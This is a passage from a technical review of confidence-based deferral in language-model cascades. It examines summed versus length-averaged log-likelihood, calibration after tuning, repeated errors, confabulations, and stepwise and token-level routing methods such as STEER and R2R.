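| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Tuning made all three models more accurate but much worse calibrated. The larger model in each family had a lower error after tuning, at 0.11 for Llama, 0.14 for Qwen3 and 0.25 for Gemma. The tuning itself caused most of the loss of calibration. The chat template, which marks the user's and the model's turns, added less than 3 percentage points on average.

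The error figures in the table probably cover only the chosen letter, although the paper describes them as covering all four options. If Gemma 3 4B gave its chosen letter a probability of 100% on every question, its error across all four options would be about 0.21, half the value in the table. If the figures do cover only the chosen letter, the tuned Gemma gives nearly 100% to whichever letter it picks, right or wrong, and the tuned Qwen3 4B gives about 97% on average.

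Tuning that damages calibration can still improve the ranking, as it did in the tests by Tao and colleagues. Xie and colleagues tuned Qwen3 4B further in three ways on the same data and measured both calibration and ranking. On four classification tasks, they used the probabilities of the labels, as described above. On the other three tasks, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The confidence measure used for classification is therefore closer to normalised log-likelihood.

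| Version of Qwen3 4B | AUROC, all seven tasks | AUROC, four classification tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further tuning | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.163 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.117 |

Reinforcement learning and DPO both reduced the calibration error, and neither changed the average AUROC by much more than 0.02. These results give little support to the abstract's claim that the two methods made confidence less reliable. However, the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of that first round.

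The benefit of supervised tuning may not extend to other data. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning, which is usually supervised, made models overconfident on MMLU regardless of the tuning dataset. Xie and colleagues tuned and tested on the same seven tasks, whereas general instruction data is quite different from MMLU's exam questions. Training with log loss pushes a model's probabilities to match the tuning data, but doesn't guarantee that they will be accurate on other questions.

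Extreme probabilities also make a threshold harder to use. Xie and colleagues let Qwen3 4B look up a TriviaQA question when its confidence in its answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a confidence between those values. After supervised tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

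The score can also miss mistakes made during reasoning, because once a model has written out its working and reached a result, the tokens of the final answer are nearly certain even if the working is wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the parameters the same. In a formula that combined six confidence signals, the log-probability of the 8-billion-parameter model's final answer had a weight of +0.13 with reasoning off and -0.18 with reasoning on. With reasoning on, a more probable answer was therefore more likely to be wrong if the other five signals were equal.

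A signal can have a negative weight in a combination and still correlate positively with correctness when used alone. The result therefore doesn't show that the score is misleading by itself, although Althoubi's abstract presents it as a reversal of the signal. The weight was also negative in both modes for the 32-billion-parameter model. The result is still a reason to check the score on a reasoning model before relying on it.

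### Errors that the model repeats

The log loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, even when it is false. If four out of five texts on a subject repeat a misconception, an ideally trained model gives the misconception a probability of 80%. Such a wrong answer gets a high score because the model has learned its training data well.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, suggest that misconceptions may be one cause of errors that a model makes every time, though they did not test this. They tested four models from 2024 on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers from it. They classed the error as repeated if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, and as varying otherwise. The table gives the score's AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers.

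| Model | SciQ, repeated errors | SciQ, varying errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors | TriviaQA, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The score was much worse at detecting repeated errors in every case, and for the two Qwen models it was close to chance. Methods that compare several sampled answers, such as semantic entropy, also miss these errors because the samples agree. The gap in detection between the two kinds of error is more reliable than the exact values. The AUROC for all errors together would lie between the AUROCs for the two kinds, so it could be at most 0.71 for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, but Nguyen measured 0.828 for a model of the same name. Different prompts and answer lengths may explain the discrepancy.

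On SciQ, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of repeated errors stayed the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a greater share of the larger models' mistakes.

Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, this happened 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with reasoning on. The rate rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the models were right less than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average, but the remaining errors are probably harder to detect.

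A different model may well avoid these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. A cascade could therefore correct some of these errors by deferring, but the score does little to flag these queries for deferral.

### Invented answers and refusals

When a small model has not learned a fact, it may still write a fluent and specific answer, which researchers call a confabulation. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026), Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 were about well-known facts, 153 were about obscure ones, and 488 were about events after the intended cutoff of the training data.

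Kazei reports the score only for Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 questions correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. The mean score was about -0.10 for correct answers and -0.15 for incorrect ones, or geometric mean probabilities of 0.90 and 0.86. Kazei gives no separate mean for confabulations. By question type, the mean was -0.120 for well-known facts, -0.149 for obscure facts and -0.145 for recent events. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily between -0.2 and -0.05, and Kazei concludes that the score is too weak to be a usable predictor.

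The labels may make the score look slightly worse than it is. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, and a Gemini system with web search judged 45 of the 235 "right" answers to be wrong. Such mistakes shrink the measured difference in score between right and wrong answers, so the true gap is probably somewhat wider.

Even so, the highest-scoring confabulations scored well above the average right answer, with the top five between -0.04 and -0.05. In two of these, Qwen3-1.7B named Theodore Roosevelt instead of William Howard Taft as US president from 1909 to 1913, and Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt as chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974. Both wrong names belong to famous holders of the same office. A threshold high enough to defer these answers would also defer most of the right ones.

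Averaging may hide some of the model's uncertainty in these cases. A 25-token answer can score -0.04 even if one token, such as a surname, has a probability of only 0.37 and all the others have a probability of 1.

Kazei also looked for signs of confabulation inside Qwen3-1.7B, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of separate features. One feature triggered the opening words of a refusal, but none specifically marked confabulations. Kazei interprets this to mean that the model answers by default, and that a confabulation is an ordinary answer produced when the model lacks the fact. But the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so it could have missed a feature that marks confabulations.

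The questions about recent events show what a small model does when it lacks the information to answer. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Qwen3-1.7B refused 37%, Gemma 55% and Llama 97.5%, and they answered the rest wrongly. Qwen3-1.7B never refused a question about an earlier event, even though it got two thirds of the obscure ones wrong. It seems to refuse based more on the date in the question than on whether it has learned the answer.

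Refusals can also score highly because they are fluent, formulaic text. The five highest-scoring refusals scored between -0.04 and -0.06. A cascade that relies on the score alone would keep them, even though a larger model with newer training data might answer correctly. Qwen3-1.7B opened nearly all its refusals with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff, so an operator could catch most of them by checking the text for such a phrase.

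These questions have answers, and Qwen3-1.7B got 95 of the 488 right. 107 of them have answer dates before the stated cutoff, so some were not about recent events. The study is therefore weak evidence about questions that nobody can answer, such as those with a false premise. Deferring those would help only if the large model recognised that they had no answer.

### Ignorance and false belief

One explanation for these results is that the score detects when the model hasn't learned an answer, but not when it has learned a wrong one. If a model has not learned who directed a film, it might give 20 plausible names a probability of 5% each. In a ten-token answer where every other token is certain, the score is then ln(0.05)/10 = -0.30. If the model has instead learned a wrong name and gives it a probability of 90%, the score is -0.01. With a threshold of -0.25, the first answer would be deferred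 to the large model, but the second would not.

The results of Tan and colleagues fit this explanation but don't establish it. They sorted errors by whether repeated samples agreed, which itself measures how concentrated the probability is. Errors with concentrated probability are expected to get high scores, and sorting them this way doesn't show why the probability was concentrated.

An error could also count as repeated when the model is not close to certain. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens more likely. If a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 82% and the only alternative 18%, this setting raises the wrong answer's probability to about 95%, and all 15 samples give that answer about half the time.

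Tuning is a bigger difficulty because it can make a model give a high probability to a guess. The pretrained Gemma 3 4B was right on 49% of MMLU questions, and its confidence was on average within about 6 percentage points of its accuracy. The tuned version was right on 58%, but it seems to give nearly every letter it chooses a probability close to 100%. It must therefore put almost all its probability on one letter for many questions where the pretrained version spread it over several, and it gets many of those questions wrong.

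Some confident errors also involve facts the model has learned. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers from models that had the correct knowledge, and found that 9% to 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports the same pattern in Llama and Gemma models, and also many correct answers with low certainty. Neither ignorance nor false belief explains these errors. Dividing errors into those two kinds is still reasonable for pretrained models that answer short questions directly, but most operators use tuned models, where a high score is weaker evidence that the model has learned the answer.

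## What does averaging over tokens do to the signal?

Dividing the summed log-likelihood by the number of tokens stops a cascade from deferring answers merely because they are long. But predictable tokens raise the average and can hide an uncertain one, so the cascade tends to keep the small model's long answers and defer its short ones. In the most detailed comparison, from 2024, the plain sum did better than the average on nine datasets and worse on four. The problem is greatest for long reasoning, and some newer systems avoid it by choosing between the two models at each step or token.

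### Why the two measures favour different lengths

The logarithm of a probability is never above 0, so each extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities or leaves it unchanged. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a sum of -0.5 and a 100-token answer a sum of -5.1, although the model is equally sure of each token. With a threshold of -2, a cascade would defer every such answer of 39 tokens or more.

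Treating longer answers as less reliable is partly reasonable, because a longer answer has more places to go wrong. But an answer can also be long because the model writes in full sentences, which has little to do with whether the answer is right.

Averaging would remove the effect of length if all tokens were equally predictable. In practice, a few tokens often account for most of the doubt. Suppose an answer of N tokens has k doubtful ones with an average log-probability of -a, while the others have an average of -b, which is closer to 0. Then

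$$\text{sum} = -k(a-b) - bN, \qquad \text{average} = -b - \frac{k(a-b)}{N}$$

Each extra predictable token lowers the sum of the log-probabilities by b and moves their average up towards -b, while the doubtful part of the answer stays the same. The table compares three invented answers.

| Token probabilities | Sum | Average | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| one at 0.2, two at 0.99 | -1.63 | -0.54 | 0.20 |
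| one at 0.2, nineteen at 0.99 | -1.80 | -0.09 | 0.20 |
| twenty at 0.914 | -1.80 | -0.09 | 0.91 |

The first two answers contain the same doubtful token and have nearly equal sums. With a threshold of -0.25 on the average, the cascade defers the first and keeps the second. Adding four predictable tokens to the first answer, making seven in all, would make the cascade keep it too. If the doubtful token is the name or date that decides whether the answer is right, the two answers are about equally likely to be wrong, but the cascade defers only the shorter one.

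The third answer has no very doubtful token, yet its sum and average match those of the second. Only the lowest token probability distinguishes them. Gupta and colleagues give a real example of the second kind, a French-English translation in which most tokens have a probability near 1 and a few have one near 0. Predictable tokens add almost nothing to a sum, contrary to their argument that the many predictable tokens make this one misleadingly high. The sum's weakness is that it can't distinguish one very doubtful token from many slightly doubtful ones.

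Both length biases appear in newer models. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on translation, school mathematics and news summarisation. As answers grew longer, confidence fell when measured by summed log-likelihood and rose when measured by perplexity, which is equivalent to the average. On German-English translation, the fitted slope of uncertainty against length was 0.445 for the sum and -0.076 for perplexity. Averaging therefore reversed the bias and made it much weaker, although the exact ratio of the slopes depends on how the study scaled the two measures.

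Length affects the score even when labels are only two or three tokens long. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that raw probabilities favoured short labels by a factor of more than three, often with near certainty. Normalising by length reduced this bias but also moved most predictions to a confidence between 10% and 50%, so a threshold set for one measure would not work for the other. A token that follows "very" in a label also gets a higher probability than it would alone, which inflates the label's score.

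### The sum, the average and quantiles compared

Gupta and colleagues tested these measures in a cascade from FLAN-T5 Base to FLAN-T5 Large. The results are dated, since both models are from 2022, but few studies compare ways of combining token probabilities on as many as 17 datasets. Besides the sum and the average, the study covers quantiles of the token log-probabilities. The 0 quantile is the log-probability of the least likely token. The 0.8 quantile is the value below which 80% of an answer's token log-probabilities lie, so it is low only when most of the tokens have low probability.

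The table shows how much each measure raised or lowered the area under the deferral curve on eight of the datasets, as a percentage relative to random deferral. The last column is for a rule that the researchers trained on labelled examples.

| Dataset | Mean tokens in reference answer | Sum | Average | Minimum | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 1.9 | -2.63 | -0.31 | -2.01 | +7.29 | +10.4 |
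| TriviaQA | 4.0 | -13.09 | +3.57 | -13.09 | +2.38 | +15.47 |
| TyDiQA, Indonesian questions | 10.3 | +7.39 | +3.91 | +6.52 | 0.00 | +2.17 |
| TyDiQA, Swahili questions | 12.2 | +9.67 | -5.16 | +7.09 | -9.67 | +5.16 |
| TyDiQA, Finnish questions | 14.1 | +3.10 | 0.00 | +1.86 | -3.10 | +2.79 |
| WMT, German-French | 33.6 | 0.00 | +0.51 | +0.25 | +2.82 | +3.58 |
| WMT, French-English | 35.3 | +2.82 | -0.99 | +2.82 | +2.16 | +2.99 |
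| WMT, English-French | 54.3 | +1.16 | +0.92 | +1.16 | +1.85 | +2.32 |

Across all 17 datasets, the sum beat the average on nine, lost on four and tied on four. Ties were inevitable on BoolQ and IMDb because every answer in them is a single token. The average did worse than random deferral on MNLI, Swahili TyDiQA and French-English translation, and the sum did worse than random on MNLI and TriviaQA. The sum won by only 0.001 in area on Lambada and English-French translation. The Swahili test set has only 499 questions, so its large differences are imprecise.

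The sum's 13% loss on TriviaQA also looks worse than it is, because both models got most of these questions wrong and the areas are tiny (0.073 for the sum and 0.087 for the average). Even so, the sum was worse than chance at identifying the questions on which the large model did better. Gupta and colleagues measured its AUROC at 0.31, compared with 0.53 for the average. The answers with the lowest sums were probably often to questions that the large model couldn't answer either, which raises the question of whether the small model's error is the right thing to predict.

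On French-English translation, the queries with the lowest summed log-likelihoods had notably long outputs, whereas the average tended to defer short ones. An ideal rule, which deferred the translations that the large model improved most, also tended to defer long outputs, though less strongly than the sum did. Many of the longest translations were bad because the small model had got stuck repeating a phrase, such as "a little bit". The average tends to keep these long outputs instead of deferring them, which helps explain why it did worse than random deferral on this dataset.

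Output length can also be meaningless, as it is on MNLI. The model has to choose one of three labels, so the number of tokens depends mainly on which label it picks. This may be why the summed log-likelihood did so badly there.

### Minimum and quantile scores

The minimum avoids the dilution problem because predictable tokens can't raise it. It did better than the average on ten of the 17 datasets, worse on four and the same on three. On French-English translation, it was good at finding repeated phrases and the "??" that the model wrote for characters it couldn't represent.

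However, the minimum is also biased by length. An extra token can lower it but never raise it, so long answers tend to have lower minimums, and Gupta and colleagues found that using it led to longer outputs being deferred too. The minimum also depends entirely on one token, which may only reflect a choice between two equally good words. In most of their results, the minimum was close to the sum, probably because the least likely token usually contributes much of the sum.

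No single quantile worked well on every task. The 0.8 quantile was the best of the untrained measures on MNLI and on German-French and English-French translation, but it did almost 10% worse than random deferral on Swahili questions. On French-English translation it mostly deferred short outputs, because tokens near the start of an output tended to have lower probabilities than later ones. An operator therefore needs labelled examples to choose a quantile.

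With labelled examples, the operator can also train a rule that combines all the quantiles. Gupta and colleagues gave a small neural network 22 numbers per answer: the sum, the average and 20 quantiles. They trained it separately for each dataset, on up to 10,000 examples, to predict whether the large model would be right where the small model was wrong. For translation, the network instead predicted how much better the large model's output would be. The network did less well when given the token probabilities in their original order, because the tenth token of one answer doesn't correspond to the tenth token of another.

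This learned rule beat the average on 12 of the 17 datasets, lost on three and tied on two. Its lead over the plain sum was smaller, with nine wins, six losses and two ties. It was the most consistent method tested, and did worse than random deferral on only one dataset, by 0.22%. Besides using quantiles, the rule was trained on labels that included whether the large model was right, so some of the gain may come from those labels and not from a better summary of the token probabilities.

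Adding internal activations from both models improved the results further, especially on classification. The gain over random deferral rose from 10.4% to 12.2% on MNLI, and from 6.6% to 12.5% on the first round of ANLI, a harder version of the same task. But this requires running the first layer of the large model's decoder on every query, which operators usually can't do if they access the large model through another company's API.

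### Correcting for length without losing information

Vashurin and colleagues propose a simpler correction. They fit a straight line to the confidence and length of a sample of the model's own answers, and subtract the value that the line predicts. Applied to the score of an answer with N tokens, the correction is

$$s'(x) = s(x) - (\alpha N + \beta)$$

where α and β are the slope and intercept of the line. It needs no labels and almost no computation. What remains is whether the model was more or less confident than usual for an answer of that length.

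The correction removes every linear effect of length, including any that reflects real differences in quality. For translation, the researchers argue that there are few such differences, because output length depends mostly on input length. They say most of their tests found no significant link between length and quality, but their results show one in 45 of 72 combinations of dataset, model and quality metric. Most of these trends were weak, and they went in both directions.

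On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy clearly fell as answers grew longer, presumably because harder problems need more steps. The researchers therefore used labelled examples to fit a second line predicting quality from length, and added its prediction back to the corrected score. The table shows how much the corrections improved the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and, for translation, EuroLLM 9B. PRR is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking.

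| Measure | Translation (judged by COMET) | News summaries | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |

In translation, the correction helped the sum more than perplexity because the sum had a stronger length bias. In mathematics, it helped only perplexity. The sum already falls with length, as accuracy does, so there was little to correct. Perplexity has the opposite bias, so it makes long solutions look more reliable, although they are more often wrong.

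*TokUR* (2025) reports the same pattern on three mathematics datasets. Dividing the log-likelihood by length consistently lowered its AUROC for detecting wrong solutions. Length alone, with shorter solutions counted as more reliable, was competitive with established methods. Normalisation matters less on short answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) found that it made only minor and inconsistent differences on short-answer questions about images. However, the confidence measure tested there compares several sampled answers, and only one part of it uses token probabilities.

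Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens is most useful when answer length is a matter of style, but it is harmful when length reflects the difficulty of the query. An operator can check this on labelled queries by comparing the AUROC of the summed log-likelihood, the average log-likelihood and length alone for predicting the small model's errors. If length alone does well, dividing by it throws away information about which answers are wrong.

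### When the quality metric also depends on length

A length bias can also make a confidence measure look better than it is. To calculate an AUROC, researchers must label each answer right or wrong, and many do this by comparing its words with those of a reference answer, often using ROUGE-L F1. This score combines recall, the share of the reference's words that the answer matches in order, with precision, the share of the answer's words that match.

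Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "Paris" has a recall and a precision of 1, so its F1 is 1. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" also has a recall of 1, but only one of its six words matches, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{6} \cdot 1}{\frac{1}{6} + 1} = 0.29$$

Studies often count an answer as right if its F1 is above 0.5, and by that rule the second, longer answer is wrong. Its summed log-likelihood is also lower, so the evaluation credits the sum with detecting an error, even though the answers differ only in wording.

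Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when such mistakes matter. Let u be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and v the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the marking errors are unrelated to the confidence measure, their result simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (u + v - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

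With u and v both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.75 appears as 0.70. Every measure's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so their order stays correct as long as u + v is above 1. But if the errors are related to a confidence measure, its AUROC can be too high or too low, and the order can change.

The researchers tested this with eight confidence measures, seven marking methods, four models of about 7 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. They asked for answers in a single brief but complete sentence. Answer length alone looked competitive with real confidence measures when they marked answers by matching words or comparing embeddings, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. The ranking of the sum, perplexity and trained probes also changed dramatically with the marking method.

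To find out which marking method to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed best with the raters. These included AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall came next. It doesn't penalise long answers, but it can reward an answer that lists several candidates if one of them is right.

This affects how much we can trust the earlier results. Nguyen's check on TriviaQA, which looked for the reference answer inside the small model's answer, works like recall and so doesn't favour the sum. Gupta and colleagues compared strings for most tasks and used BLEURT, a trained quality metric, for translation. BLEURT scores fell with output length for every FLAN-T5 model they tested, with correlations from -0.10 to -0.58. Repeated phrases show that some of this decline was real, but the study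 doesn't establish how much came from the metric itself. The sum's advantage in translation may therefore be partly an artefact of BLEURT.

### Scoring a reasoning trace

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which makes dilution much worse. In a 2,000-token trace, changing one token's probability from 0.99 to 0.2 lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.0008. No practical threshold could detect a change that small, even if that token was the mistake that ruined the solution.

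Scoring only the tokens of the final answer avoids the dilution but measures something else. For a question x, the probability of an answer a is a sum over every trace r that the model could write:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The log-probability of the answer tokens reflects only the last factor, and only for the trace that the model wrote. Suppose half of a model's traces lead to 12 and half to 15, and the model gives the answer tokens a probability of 0.99 after either kind of trace. Across all traces, each answer has a probability of only about 0.5. Estimating the full sum requires sampling several traces, which takes far more compute.

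A third option is to score a window of tokens near the start or end of the trace. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok et al., 2026) compared such windows with statistics for the whole trace. One copy of GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, argued for a school essay's strengths as the Advocate, and another argued for its weaknesses as the Skeptic. GPT-5 mini then rated each argument and flagged severe failures such as invented evidence. The table shows the best signal for each role on two sets of essays.

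| Essays | Role | Best signal for quality | Rank correlation | Best signal for severe failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | Advocate | median of all tokens | 0.379 | maximum of first 3 | 0.849 |
| Set 7 | Skeptic | range of first 3 | 0.208 | mean of first 3 | 0.638 |
| Set 8 | Advocate | range of first 3 | 0.320 | median of first 5 | 0.759 |
| Set 8 | Skeptic | range of first 3 | 0.196 | median of first 5 | 0.630 |

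Early tokens were the strongest predictor in every case except the Advocate on Set 7, although the abstract describes them as consistently the strongest. In that case the median over the whole response did best, and the plain average over the whole response, which is the score, came close behind at 0.353. Keramati and colleagues attribute the early tokens' lead to the fact that the responses' log-probabilities differed most in the first few tokens and became much more alike in the middle.

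These results are weak evidence for using an early window in a cascade. The researchers calculated up to eight statistics for many windows and reported the best ones on the same data, which favours signals that did well by chance. The judge gave the top mark to between 76% and 93% of arguments on each criterion, which left little variation to predict. The arguments also have no right answer, so the study couldn't compare any window with the tokens of a final answer. An early window is still worth testing because it would let a cascade defer before the small model has written the whole trace.

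### Deferring one step at a time

A system can check the small model's confidence after each step of reasoning instead of once for the whole trace. Each average then covers fewer tokens, so in a 50-token step the same doubtful token lowers the average by 0.03, about 40 times as much as in the full trace. If the large model takes over for only some steps, the system also keeps the parts the small model did well.

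*Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes STEER, a system that chooses between models at each reasoning step. It measures confidence by the highest logit at each token, averaged over the step. In mathematics, it averages only over tokens in mathematical expressions, so that ordinary words don't dilute the signal. In a test on MATH500 problems, the highest logit worked better overall than the highest probability or the entropy, though all three were about equally good at finding the clearest cases of doubt.

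STEER then fits two overlapping bell curves to the confidence values of all the questions it is working on, one for confident steps and one for doubtful ones. If a step probably belongs to the confident group, the small model writes the next step; otherwise the large model does. STEER rewrites a doubtful step only if it is the first one. The method needs no labels, but it needs a batch of questions at the same stage. Splitting the 500 problems of MATH500 into ten groups lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.9%.

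The table gives average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks and three benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning. The last column is a baseline, calculated from the two models' results, for a system that sends each question to one of the models at random and uses the same amount of computation as STEER.

| Models | Tasks | Small model | Large model | STEER | STEER's computation, relative to large model | Choosing by lot |
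|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | mathematics | 36.2% | 44.9% | 44.9% | 82% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | other | 47.8% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 69% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | mathematics | 35.3% | 38.7% | 39.3% | 62% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | other | 27.9% | 54.0% | 45.5% | 70% | 44.3% |

STEER beat the lottery by 1.2 to 2.5 points. It matched or slightly exceeded the large model in mathematics with less computation, but scored 5 to 9 points lower on other reasoning. The abstract highlights a 20% relative gain in accuracy over the large model on the AIME competition, with 48% less computation. That is a rise from 8.3% to 10.0%, or two more correct answers out of 120. Lee and colleagues tried several thresholds for each method and chose the best, so the results may be better than an operator would get on new questions.

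### Deferring one token at a time

Deferring one token at a time requires no averaging. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) applies Chow's rule to each token. If the small model's highest next-token probability is below a threshold, the large model picks that token, and the small model continues from there.

Many doubtful tokens are harmless, though. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 32-billion-parameter one from the same DeepSeek family, on 7.6 million tokens that the large model wrote. Given the same preceding text, the small model would have chosen a different token only 10.8% of the time. Another language model classified fewer than half of these differences, 4.9% of all tokens, as changing the meaning or the reasoning. The rest were variations such as "let's" and "let us". These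 meaningful differences made up 2.8% of tokens in mathematics and 9.7% in general question answering.

The small model's uncertainty was a good indicator of which tokens mattered. Its mean entropy was 1.70 at those tokens and 0.45 elsewhere. Fu and colleagues trained a router with 56 million parameters to find these tokens, using the small model's 100 highest logits, its internal activations and the token's identity. Without the logits, accuracy on AIME fell from 55% to 47%, although the system called the large model slightly more often.

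| Method | Average accuracy | Large model's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model alone | 10% | 0% |
| 14B model alone | 43% | – |
| R2R, 1.5B and 32B | 46% | 11% to 15% |
| 32B model alone | 50% | 100% |

The percentages here are averages over AIME, a coding benchmark and a set of graduate-level science questions. Routers that picked one model for each whole query reached only 29% to 31%, even though they used more than twice as many parameters per token on average as R2R. These routers all chose before the small model had answered, so the experiment doesn't compare R2R with a cascade that defers by the score.

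R2R called the large model mostly at the beginning and end of each line of thought in a trace, and less often in the final reply. The important tokens were therefore spread through the reasoning, so a single window at the start may not catch most errors.

The savings are smaller than the token shares suggest. Before the large model can write a token, it has to process everything the small model has written since the large model's last turn. It can do this in parallel, which is fast but still takes computation that the study's measure leaves out. R2R produced tokens 2.8 times as fast as the 32B model on AIME. Because its answers were longer, it finished them only 2.3 times as fast, in 218 seconds instead of 498.

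A simple token-level cascade is slower still if it hands over often, since each call to the large model yields just one token. Narasimhan and colleagues address this with speculative decoding, in which the small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Ordinary speculative decoding accepts or replaces tokens so that the output follows the large model's probabilities. Their version instead aims for a mixture

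$$\pi(v) = (1-\delta)\,q(v) + \delta\,p(v)$$

where q(v) and p(v) are the small and large models' probabilities for token v. The switch δ is 1 if the small model's highest probability is below the threshold, and 0 otherwise. A confident token from the small model therefore stays even if the large model disagrees. In tests on Gemma and T5 models from before 2025, this gave a better trade-off between quality and speed than either a sequential cascade or ordinary speculative decoding.

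Because the large model checks every draft, this approach saves time but not computation. It also requires the operator to run both models together and read the large model's token probabilities.

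## Is the small model's error the right thing to predict?

The small model's error is only partly the right thing to predict. Deferring a query helps when the small model is wrong and the large model is right, so the best rule compares the two models' chances of being right. The small model's confidence ranks queries the same way if the large model is almost always right, but not if both models fail on the same hard questions. In tests from 2026, both models were wrong on between 11% and 67% of queries. Rules that predict the large model's advantage directly have so far given mixed results.

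### The optimal deferral rule

Let p_S(x) and p_L(x) be the probabilities that the small and large models, respectively, answer query x correctly. Let c be the cost of calling the large model divided by the cost of an error. At c = 0.1, the operator would pay for up to ten calls to avoid one error.

Keeping the small model's answer has an expected loss of 1 - p_S(x). Deferring has an expected loss of 1 - p_L(x), plus c for the call. Deferring is therefore better when

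$$p_L(x) - p_S(x) > c$$

Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that no other rule has a lower expected loss. Chow's rule is the special case in which the large model is always right, so that p_L(x) is 1.

An operator with a fixed budget doesn't need to know c and can defer the queries with the largest gap between the models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, give a short proof. If a deferred query has a smaller gap than one the cascade keeps, swapping the two raises the expected accuracy, so no selection can beat the one with the largest gaps. They also split the gap into two parts:

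$$p_L(x) - p_S(x) = P(\text{rescue}) - P(\text{harm})$$

A rescue is a query that the small model gets wrong and the large model gets right, and a harm is the reverse. If both models are right or both are wrong, deferral costs money without changing accuracy. A rule that predicts only the small model's errors treats shared failures as rescues and ignores harms.

### When confidence alone is enough

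Deferring the small model's least confident answers first produces the best possible deferral curve if the large model's advantage in accuracy grows as the small model's chance of being right falls. The large model may also do worse on hard queries, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly than the small model's.

The invented example below does not meet this condition. It has four groups of queries of equal size, and the operator knows exactly how likely the small model is to be right in each.

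| Group | Small model right | Large model right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 2 | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| 3 | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 40 points |

The small model alone is right on 57.5% of queries and the large model on 78.75%. If only one group can be deferred, the confidence rule defers group 3, where the small model is weakest. But the large model is hardly better on that group, so accuracy rises only to 58.75%. The optimal rule defers group 4 instead, which raises accuracy to 67.5%.

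| Deferral rate | By confidence | By lot | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58.75% | 62.8% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 68.75% | 68.1% | 76.25% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 73.4% | 77.5% |

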